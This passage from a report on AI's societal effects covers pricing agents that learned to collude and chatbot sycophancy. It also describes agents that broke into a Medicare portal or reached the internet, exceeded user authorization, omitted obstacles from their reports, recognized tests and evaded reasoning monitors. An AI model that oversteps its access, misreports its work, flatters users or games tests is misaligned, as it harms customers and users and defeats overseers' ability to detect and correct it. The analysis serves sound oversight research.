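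At first the programs chose prices at random, then they gradually shifted to the prices with the highest estimates. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and measured profits on a scale from the competitive level (0 percent) to the monopoly level (100 percent). With two programs competing, profits reached about 85 percent, which would be a daily profit of €32 for each firm in the table. With three programs they reached 64 percent, and with four they reached 56 percent. Random swings in demand reduced the two-program figure to between 70 and 80 percent, depending on the size of the swings.

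High prices could also mean that the programs had learned badly. To rule this out, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its own price in the next round, and both then raised their prices back to the earlier level, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 percent of cases, the initial cut was unprofitable. When the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, which made retaliation impossible, profits stayed close to the competitive level.

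Nobody had programmed them to retaliate, and they could not communicate. Their designers had given them the goal of profit, and they learned to achieve it at customers' expense. But the market was simulated, and learning was very slow. With typical settings, it took about 850,000 rounds for their behavior to stabilize, which is more than a year and a half for a shop that changes its prices every minute. The programs started to raise prices much earlier than that.

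Learning methods other than Q-learning often lead to competitive prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard ones in a harsher market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had ended close to the competitive price. In one exception, both sellers used UCB, a method that favours options that might still turn out well, and prices stayed near the maximum. Software that learns to price therefore doesn't always raise prices, but a company may not know whether the software it buys is the kind that does.

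### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a federal office in real time, so that drivers can find the cheapest fuel. The same data let stations watch their rivals' prices. Pricing software that used AI became widely available to stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) examined its effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the first study of a real market where such software was in widespread use.

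No public list shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers had to infer which ones had. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, explain how in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and to the weather. If at least two of these four habits changed most sharply within the same four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20 percent of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, as the software was arriving.

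Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because an ambitious manager might buy the software and also raise margins (the retail price minus the wholesale price) for other reasons. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a stand-in for a push from headquarters, which should have little to do with any one station's manager. With this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent.

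Margins did not rise at stations with no competitor nearby. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted the software, and then by almost 40 percent. These results fit much better with the idea that the software weakened competition than with the idea that it just predicted demand better, which should have helped stations without competitors too.

An earlier draft, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), identified adopters slightly differently and estimated a lower average effect, 9 percent. In markets with two stations, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank, if both stations adopted the software. The rise began only about a year after both had done so, as one would expect if the software had to learn. Stations also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their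 own, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

This is the best real-world evidence that ordinary AI products can have a collective effect. Its two main weaknesses are that the researchers guessed who the adopters were, and that a brand that rolled out new software may have changed its pricing policy at the same time. Also, no one outside the industry knows whether neighbouring stations used the same software supplier. If they did, the software could have coordinated their prices by drawing on data from all of them, without learning anything about retaliation.

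It is also unclear how far the effect was unintended. Software companies advertise higher profits, and stations buy the product to get them. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies. If a station owner's margin rose because the station across the road had bought similar software, the owner may not have known that competition had weakened. In more than 20 US lawsuits filed in 2022 and 2023, tenants and other plaintiffs allege more deliberate conduct, claiming that landlords used software from the company RealPage to coordinate higher rents.

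### Language models need no training period

Q-learning programs learn slowly, so many economists doubted that they would collude in practice. A company is unlikely to put up with hundreds of thousands of rounds of bad prices while its program learns. Language models can start setting prices at once because their makers have already trained them.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 in almost the same simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each round, each copy saw up to 100 rounds of past prices, along with its own sales and profits. It then wrote plans for its next turn and set a price. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or retaliation, or disclose that the competitor was also a language model.

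Prices ended up above the competitive level within 300 rounds, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far above. Fish and colleagues ran two versions 21 times each. One repeated that the model should avoid anything that undermined profitability, and the other pointed out that charging less than the competitor usually means more sales. The first version led to clearly higher prices and to profits close to those of a monopoly, even though the second version's point about sales was no new information for either model. A shopkeeper could easily write either version without thinking about competition.

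To investigate the cause, the researchers searched the model's written plans. Of more than 88,000 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then returned to early rounds of finished runs, replaced the model's plan with a sentence such as advice to avoid drastic price cuts, and let the model choose again. It set substantially higher prices. So expressing a fear of price wars in the plan raises prices, whatever lies behind that fear, but such sentences were too rare for this to be the whole explanation.

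Fish and colleagues report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much newer model. They add that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, Xianyu, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. So far, though, the evidence that language models raise each other's prices comes from laboratory experiments.

### Small differences that break up collusion

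Two copies of one model with the same instructions may settle on a high price unusually easily. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the agents differ. Similar agents raised prices 22 percent above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10 percent when one agent gave more weight to future profits than the other, and to 7 percent when one had better data. Adding more competitors or having a language model compete with a Q-learning program broke up the collusion.

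Differences between agents did not always help customers. When the agents used models of different sizes, collusion became more stable because one led and the other followed. Fish and colleagues also found that prices stayed high when firms used different kinds of pricing agents. The two teams' findings partly agree, since prices 7 percent above the competitive level are still too high. But real markets contain many kinds of sellers, so the laboratory figures for identical agents are probably closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

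How a company connects a model to its market can matter as much as the model. Bichler and colleagues tried two arrangements. In one, the model received the full record of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round. In the other, it received only a summary of its own results and, every 25 rounds, set how often to charge each price. Prices stayed high when both sellers used the first arrangement, even in the market where the cheaper seller gets every customer, but drifted toward competitive levels when both used the second.

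The difference arises because an agent that sees its rival holding a high price can hold one too. If it sees only its own results, it finds that high prices earned little whenever the rival undercut them, so it sets lower prices in its next plan. A company might choose the second arrangement just because it sends fewer queries to the model and so costs less. That choice would affect what customers pay, although nobody involved had thought of it as a decision about competition.

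When Bichler and colleagues mixed different arrangements, the prices sometimes never settled. One agent set a high price, and the other learned to stay just below it and take the customers. The first then briefly cut its price to win some of them back before raising it again. Both sellers could keep their prices above cost this way for a long time. These agents could not exchange messages, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which planned together on a message board. Each responded only to the market, but together they produced a stable pattern that neither had been instructed to create.

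These experiments suggest that it is hard to certify a pricing agent as safe by testing it alone, because the same agent may compete against one rival and collude with another. Bichler and colleagues also found that language models earned more than slow-learning algorithms, which gives companies a reason to switch to language models. But the models had little advantage over algorithms that make full use of rivals' prices.

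### How approval ratings produced a flatterer

Chatbots affect people more directly than pricing software, and their proxy objective is often the user's approval. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was strikingly sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of accuracy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

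OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some made-up scores show how this could happen. A user who shouted at his sister asks whether he was right. The main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6. Users' ratings give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9.

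| Weight of users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Training favours flattery over the honest answer only when users' ratings count for more than a third of the total. A developer could try a weight of 20 percent, find nothing wrong, and then make another seemingly harmless change that causes training to favour flattery. This is consistent with OpenAI's account, in which each change had looked beneficial on its own.

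OpenAI's checks before release also relied partly on users' approval. A small group of users tried the new model and liked it. Automated tests of its behaviour looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

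At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI concedes in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default personality could not suit them all. The company changed the model's instructions within two days and started restoring the old version the next day. Its account explains well how a proxy led to behavior nobody intended, but gives no figures on how many people acted on the bad advice.

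### What flattering advice does to people

Flattery extended beyond one faulty update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. They gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 percent of cases. When given statements about harmful acts, such as deceiving someone, the models endorsed the act 47 percent of the time.

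Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments to test whether this affects people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read either a flattering answer or one that agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot set up either to flatter them or not. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing.

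| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right, flattering compared with non-flattering AI | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

The effects were much smaller for real conflicts than for imaginary ones, as one might expect, since people know more about their own quarrels. But they appeared after participants had a conversation of only eight rounds with the chatbot. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found that the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or that person's perspective, which may partly explain the effects.

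These figures compare two chatbots, and the experiments had no group that received no advice, so some of the difference may have arisen because the other chatbot talked people out of believing they were right. The researchers also asked about intentions immediately afterwards, and nobody checked whether the participants apologized the following week. As Cheng and colleagues point out, the verdicts of a Reddit forum reflect mostly American views of good behaviour.

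Participants rated the flattering answers about 9 percent higher for quality, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains on approval will therefore tend to produce more flattery, and users who could switch to a blunter product may not want to. As in the pricing markets, the harm falls on someone who had no say. The user gets an answer he likes and the company gets a satisfied customer, but the person he quarrelled with waits longer for an apology.

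### A million and a half conversations

Experiments can't show how often such things happen in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?*, written partly by Anthropic staff, estimates this from 1.5 million conversations with Claude during one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read and classified the conversations and summarized common patterns. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to false beliefs, to moral judgments that were not really their own, or to actions that did not fit their values.

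Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent). Milder cases were more common, and their frequency depended heavily on the subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

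Claude usually did this by agreeing too readily with what a user already believed, and rarely by inventing facts. In some conversations it confirmed a user's belief that they were the victim of an elaborate conspiracy, and treated technical glitches and chance meetings as proof. In others it wrote whole series of romantic messages, which users sent almost word for word. Some users later regretted this and said the messages did not sound like them.

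The researchers found signs of actual harm as well as potential harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018 percent, a user had done something they regretted. They regard these as minimum figures because people who regret taking advice may never return to say so.

That is reasonable, but errors can also push the figures up. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in 2,000 harmless conversations, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05 percent. The researchers found that over 95 percent of the classifier's ratings were within one severity level of human judges' ratings, which is good agreement for common cases but leaves room for doubt about very rare ones.

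Even at a rate of 0.076 percent, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily. But that total is little evidence of steering unless the cases push people in the same direction. Users also played a part. In the most common pattern, they actively sought agreement and built on it, and the conversation escalated from there.

Two further findings support the idea that approval ratings reward this behaviour. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with at least moderate potential for harm than to others. A model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness also sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential for harm. So a company can't remove the problem just by replacing its users' ratings with scores from a model trained this way.

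Among conversations on which users had given feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers do not claim to know why. New versions of Claude came out around then, but the people who gave feedback may also have changed, or users may have come to trust AI with more personal matters.

### Agreeing with everyone

Whether chatbots steer public opinion depends on which direction they push people. Suppose a country has 100 voters, split evenly between two parties, and all of them discuss politics with a flattering chatbot that tells each of them they are right. Both sides may become more certain and less willing to compromise, but the vote is still 50 to 50. If the chatbot instead had a slight bias that changed the minds of two voters on one side, the result would be 52 to 48, even though the other 98 noticed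 no effect.

Measures of flattery can't distinguish these cases. *Who's in Charge?* found at least moderate potential for harm in about 5 percent of conversations on society and culture, but a conversation that confirmed a left-wing conspiracy theory would count the same as one that confirmed a right-wing theory. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues concerned personal quarrels, and people may hold their political loyalties more firmly than their views of such quarrels.

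Flattery makes people surer of whatever they already believe. Competition between chatbots offers little protection, because models from every company that Cheng and colleagues tested endorsed users' conduct too readily. This added certainty matters most for things that depend on people doubting themselves a little, such as apologizing, seeing a doctor about strange thoughts, or listening to the other side. A society could become worse at all of these without any change in majority opinion on issues such as taxes.

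### Which effects amount to steering?

The increase in German petrol margins counts as steering, on a small scale. It went in one direction, affected pricing decisions in many towns, and took about a year to appear, so it was not a brief disturbance. It also fits the first three of the four steps that the worry requires, although sellers did want higher profits. But it involved a few cents a litre in one industry, and the evidence depends on inferring which stations had adopted the software. Language models could have similar effects in far more markets, since any shop could use one without a training period. For now that is a prediction from simulations, and the results on mixed groups of agents suggest that it will come true in only some markets.

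The GPT-4o update reached many more people than the petrol software, but OpenAI withdrew it within days, so it is closer to a large accident than to steering. The conversations in which Claude encouraged someone's delusions are local harms. They can be disastrous for the person and their family, but one user may come to believe that the secret service is following him and another that she is a prophet, so these delusions don't shift society as a whole in any one direction.

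Everyday flattery by AI is the hardest case to classify. It pushes users of many products in the same direction, and companies have a commercial reason to let it continue, but nobody has measured how long its effects last. It is a product flaw if people are as ready to apologize the next morning as they would have been anyway. But if a year of such conversations leaves them a little less willing to admit fault, AI is already changing how people treat each other in a way no company planned.

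## Would people notice and correct the effects in time?

All three views accept that capable AI will have surprising effects. They disagree most about whether people would notice and correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, expect people to notice most problems while they are small and fix them by ordinary means. Bengio and others who worry about a single powerful system think it might hide its conduct or resist correction. In Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, people may see what is happening and carry on anyway, because any company or country that stopped alone would lose out to the others.

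Correction can fail because nobody notices the harm, nobody is able to act, or nobody is willing to make the necessary sacrifices. Avoiding one of these failures is little evidence of avoiding the others. For example, a company that is excellent at detecting harm may still keep a harmful product on sale.

### Evidence that arrives too late

Anyone who wants to control a new technology faces the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits have grown up around it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

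The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence to make good decisions about AI but may get it too late to act on it. The panel thinks the speed of adoption makes this worse. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and over a billion people now use conversational AI every week.

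Evidence of a small effect can take years to collect. Suppose a benefits office wrongly rejects 10 percent of claims, and a new AI system raises this to 11 percent. By a standard rule of thumb, researchers would need about 15,000 claims decided with AI and 15,000 decided without it to detect the difference reliably. If the office runs a trial with 500 AI decisions a month, that would take two and a half years, and other offices may have bought the system and let their staff go by then. If the AI doubled the error rate to 20 percent, the office would need only about 200 claims in each group and would know within two weeks.

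The dilemma is therefore much worse for small effects than for large ones. It is milder when people can still reverse the change. For example, an office that keeps its experienced staff during the trial can return to the old method if the results are bad. The panel calls the dilemma serious but "not insurmountable".

### When OpenAI stopped

OpenAI interrupted its work several times in 2026. According to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded to the Hugging Face breach by halting research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It later suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

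OpenAI had not previously monitored every run in which models used tools. Its new system starts with detectors that check a model's internal activity at every word fragment and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. The investigators alert staff if they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

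Monitoring needs several stages because misconduct is rare. Suppose 100 of a million runs contain something serious, and the first detector catches 95 of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless runs. Staff would have to review about 10,000 false alarms to find the 95 real cases. A second check that removed 99 percent of the false alarms would leave about 100 of them. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored models use, so a company in a hurry has a reason to monitor less.

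In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October.

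OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model did worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty about its own actions, Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorized without checking with them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing tasks. This is part of the difficulty, because users want an agent that gets past obstacles, but some obstacles are meant to stop it.

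This is the best recent evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. OpenAI found a fault before release and accepted a commercial loss, although no law required it to. But outsiders have to take much of the account on trust. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge, quoted by tbreak, called the August announcement "the case for safety by press release" and questioned whether a company's voluntary measures can work if no government checks them. In October METR and Redwood Research said a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

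OpenAI held back one faulty model, then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which still had a milder form of the fault. The company reported in the model's system card, a document on its abilities and risks, that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. The blogger thezvi quotes the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and argues that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models improve.

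### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on the 19th in Canberra), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. The agent broke into a statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, after the site blocked its access to some information. It retrieved some non-public data, including internal file names, but OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

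Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed at the time. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the break-in on 11 August, during a review it began after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI told the agency responsible for the website on 10 September. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it nine days later.

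| Delay | Days |
|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's discovery | 54 |
| From the discovery to OpenAI's email | 30 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 |

More than half of the delay came before anyone knew there was anything to report. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the next 30 days to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI then wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours until the agency's daily check.

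The intrusion went unnoticed for three months, and the agent did not have to hide it because nobody was looking. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also ask why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government has since set up a taskforce, asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected platform, and planned an AI safety law for 2027. These corrections might never have started if the much more conspicuous attack on Hugging Face had not prompted OpenAI to search its old records.

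### Reports from many places

The United Nations panel notes that in aeronautics and pharmaceuticals, outsiders assess safety by common standards, and says that without something similar, the safety of AI largely depends on developers' goodwill. It also recommends wider use of incident databases, as in other high-risk industries. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain such databases for AI, and the European Union will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents.

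Sharing reports helps most with rare faults. Suppose 50 companies each run an agent on 100 jobs, and the agent has a fault that appears once in a thousand jobs. Any one company has about a 10 percent chance of seeing the fault, and a company that sees it may dismiss it as a freak event. Together, the companies should see it about five times, which is enough for someone to look for a common cause. This works only if companies report the mistakes they see, including harmless ones.

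AI developers have started to disclose some of the problems they find. In September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing such cases. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. It has also agreed to give four outside evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to internal models and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

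The pressure has come partly from outside. California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company named the evaluators, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI also linked the evaluations to an accord it had signed at the White House. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly count lawsuits and political pressure as ordinary means of control, since societies have used them against careless companies before. But they began to work only after something had gone badly wrong in public.

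### Models that recognize a test

All checks before release rely on the assumption that a model will behave the same way after release. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, could make that assumption false. Suppose a model would break a rule in 5 percent of real tasks, recognizes 90 percent of tests, and always behaves well in the ones it recognizes. Testers would see it break the rule in only 0.5 percent of tests, a tenth of the real rate.

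Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make the model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, and testers may not know which. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, but this does not prove that its test results make it look too safe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognized that they were being tested and misbehaved in order to pass. In a December 2026 post, OpenAI described a study of models with high scores for "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about how someone will judge their work. These models heeded warnings more often in real use than in similar tests.

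Developers can also monitor a model's written reasoning, as OpenAI did to find cheating in its training runs, but this method may be becoming less effective. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests. The company had warned in September that more capable systems "can become harder to monitor". According to thezvi, monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but he expects the reasoning will soon be of little use in the cases that matter most.

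The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *AI Deception* similarly concludes that current detection tools are not keeping pace and that none is sufficient alone. OpenAI now combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and with AI agents that look for misconduct. In July it wrote that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use, so developers should limit and monitor early releases and be able to withdraw a model.

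This is the most important evidence in the debate about the fear of one system escaping control. Slow organizations can learn to respond faster, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule is meant to make it do so. But responding faster helps only with misconduct that somebody detects. So far, investigators have found plenty of misconduct in test records and written reasoning. These methods therefore still work at least some of the time, but nobody can tell from the cases investigators caught how many they missed.

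### Harm that sets off no alarm

Hindustan Times notes that people can also lose control gradually, as a system's performance declines and human monitoring weakens. Such a loss is less definite than a break-in, which has a date and a victim. Many alarms are poorly suited to detecting gradual changes because they compare the present with the recent past. Suppose the benefits office investigates whenever wrongful rejections rise by more than 20 percent in a month. If they rise by 2 percent a month, they will be 27 percent higher after a year and 61 percent higher after two, without ever triggering an investigation.

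The office could catch this by comparing each month with the level before it introduced AI, but it would still need to show that AI was the cause, which can take a lot of luck. Researchers could measure the effect of pricing software at petrol stations in Germany only because a federal agency already had years of price records and most stations never adopted the software. Even so, the first draft of their study appeared in 2020, three years after the software became widely available. By comparison, OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but that change was sudden and visible to millions of users.

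Most effects on beliefs and institutions are less well recorded than petrol prices. There is no systematic record of how willing people were to apologize in 2022, and there may soon be few people who have never asked a chatbot for advice to compare with those who have. A society could therefore get very good at handling incidents like the Hugging Face breach and still miss a slow change of the kind Kulveit and colleagues describe.

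### Skills that people need to switch AI off

People may notice a problem but be unable to correct it if they can no longer do the work themselves. The United Nations panel warns that AI can undermine critical thinking when people use it to replace mental effort, which researchers call cognitive offloading. The panel makes this point about education, so it is only indirect evidence about experienced professionals. But the same mechanism could make people worse at correcting errors in any job where they are supposed to check AI's work.

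In a hypothetical clinic, doctors find 90 of every 100 tumours on scans without AI and 95 with it. After a few years of relying on AI, they would find only 80 by themselves.

| | Without AI | With AI | Loss from switching AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI arrives | 90 | 95 | 5 |
| A few years later | 80 | 95 | 15 |

The clinic's results look excellent throughout, so nobody has a reason to investigate. Yet switching the AI off now would harm patients three times as much as it would have at the start, and the doctors are worse at noticing its mistakes. Lock-in can arise this way without any bad decision, because using the AI helps patients every year. To detect lock-in, researchers have to test the doctors without AI, both before and after they get used to it. Comparing doctors with and without AI on the same day would show only that the AI helps.

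Skill loss is not always a problem. Few people can still do long division quickly, but calculators rarely fail in ways that matter. Losing a skill becomes dangerous when a system may have faults that only a skilled person would recognize, or when an institution might need to stop using the system at short notice. In June 2026, India's central bank proposed that banks should be able to override, suspend or deactivate their models, including with a kill switch. That switch is much more useful if a bank's staff can still assess loans without the model.

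People increasingly rely on AI to oversee AI. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. METR's investigators needed the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read the records of the Hugging Face breach. People could hardly search billions of agent runs by hand, so without AI there would often be no oversight at all. But an AI monitor may share the blind spots of the models it watches, and people who read only its summaries would struggle to find out.

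### A record that would settle more

The events of 2026 are too few, and too concentrated in one company, to decide between the three views. Over the next few years, the following results would be more informative.

| What to measure | Result that would favour ordinary control | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Time from an agent's misconduct to its discovery | Falls from weeks to hours, as live alarms catch most cases | Stays long, with most cases found by later searches or by victims |
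| Behaviour in tests and in real use | Tests predict the amount and kind of misconduct | Serious misconduct appears that tests missed, and written reasoning gives no hint of it |
| Products that are profitable but harmful | Companies or regulators withdraw them once the harm is clear | They stay in use because rivals would gain |
| Work done without AI | Regular exercises show that people can still do it | Institutions cannot stop using a system that they know is faulty |

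Bad results in the first row would mostly show negligence, which better rules might fix. Bad results in the second row would support the fear that a capable system could escape human control, especially if models also resisted attempts to stop them. The last two rows matter most for assessing the risk of gradual disempowerment. Good results in the first two rows would be weak evidence against that risk, because people can respond quickly to every incident and still depend more on AI each year.

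A falling number of reported incidents would be hard to interpret, since agents might be behaving better or hiding more. Outside evaluators could reduce this doubt by secretly staging misconduct in a company's systems and counting how much the monitors find. If the monitors find 190 of 200 staged cases, a year with few reports is fairly good evidence that misconduct of that kind is rare, but if they find only 40, it is very weak evidence.

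## What formal risk analyses conclude

Governments and companies have to decide what to allow without waiting for several more years of records. Many turn to risk analyses, which estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. For familiar hazards such as house fires, analysts count past cases. No comparable record exists of how often AI has steered a society in a direction no one chose, so analysts have borrowed methods from industries that plan for accidents they have never had.

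### Counting small failures to predict a large one

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale attempt to estimate the chance of a catastrophe by breaking it into smaller events. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) use it as their example in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Engineers had few reactor disasters to count, but they could estimate how often parts and people failed. They combined these estimates in two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from one fault and branches according to whether each safety system works.

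Suppose an AI agent at a power company tries a forbidden command on one working day in 100. A filter misses one such command in 20, and the engineer on duty misses one in 10 of those that get past the filter. A forbidden command then gets through about once in 20,000 working days at one company, but about once every 20 working days across 1,000 companies using the same agent.

This arithmetic works only if the analyst has listed the ways things can go wrong, because an unlisted failure counts as having a probability of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that nuclear engineers can mostly list these failures, but that people who assess general-purpose AI can't, because the systems work in open-ended settings and their errors may not look like errors.

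Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues propose one method for assessing the risks of AI systems. Assessors go through a fixed list of a system's features instead of choosing familiar scenarios. The list covers what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it affects. Assessors trace paths forward from these features to possible harms, then backward from the harms. They estimate a band of risk and write down their assumptions, since there is no failure record from which to calculate an exact probability.

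Working backward from a harm is more useful when nobody has foreseen the abilities involved. An analyst who starts from a blackout can ask what access a system would need to cause one, and the power company can then withhold that access without knowing which skills the next model will have. But somebody must first name the harm. That is easy for a blackout, but analysts would probably overlook a slow decline in people's willingness to admit fault.

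### Why an ability is not yet a risk

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* grew out of a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. One of its main points is that analysts should treat a model's abilities as "risk sources, not risks in themselves". The harm an ability does depends on who uses it, against whom, and how well the target defends itself.

Suppose 1,000 criminals each attempt 10 break-ins a year, 1 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim €50,000. The yearly damage is €5 million. A new AI model then attracts another 1,000 criminals who lacked the skill before, and doubles everyone's success rate. The damage rises to €20 million. If companies also use the model to find and repair their own flaws, and this halves the success rate, the damage is €10 million, although the model's score on a hacking test is the same.

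An emergent ability is only the first step in a causal chain that may lead to harm. GPT-3's sudden skill at three-digit addition surprised researchers but endangered no one. Even an unremarkable improvement in writing emails could do a lot of harm if it made fraud cheap to commit.

Analysts can quantify the steps in a chain of events using test results, records of past incidents or expert judgment. Jackson and colleagues find faults in all three. Tests show that an ability exists but provide little evidence of how often people will use it or what will follow. Records of cyberattacks rarely include whether AI was involved. Experts struggle to give informed estimates without earlier data to check them against.

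One method, by Malcolm Murray and colleagues, combines these sources. Experts use a model's test results to estimate how much the model would help an attacker at each step. The analysts turn each set of estimates into a range of plausible values, and a computer repeatedly picks a random value from each range and calculates the damage. The resulting spread of possible yearly losses reflects the experts' uncertainty. Murray and colleagues have also tried replacing the human experts with language models, which saves a great deal of time but means relying on AI to judge how dangerous AI is.

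### Lines that trigger a response

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer has promised to act, for instance by tightening security or delaying a release. Several AI companies have published frameworks based on these thresholds. Thresholds are attractive because a developer can respond to a new ability without predicting exactly how it would lead to harm.

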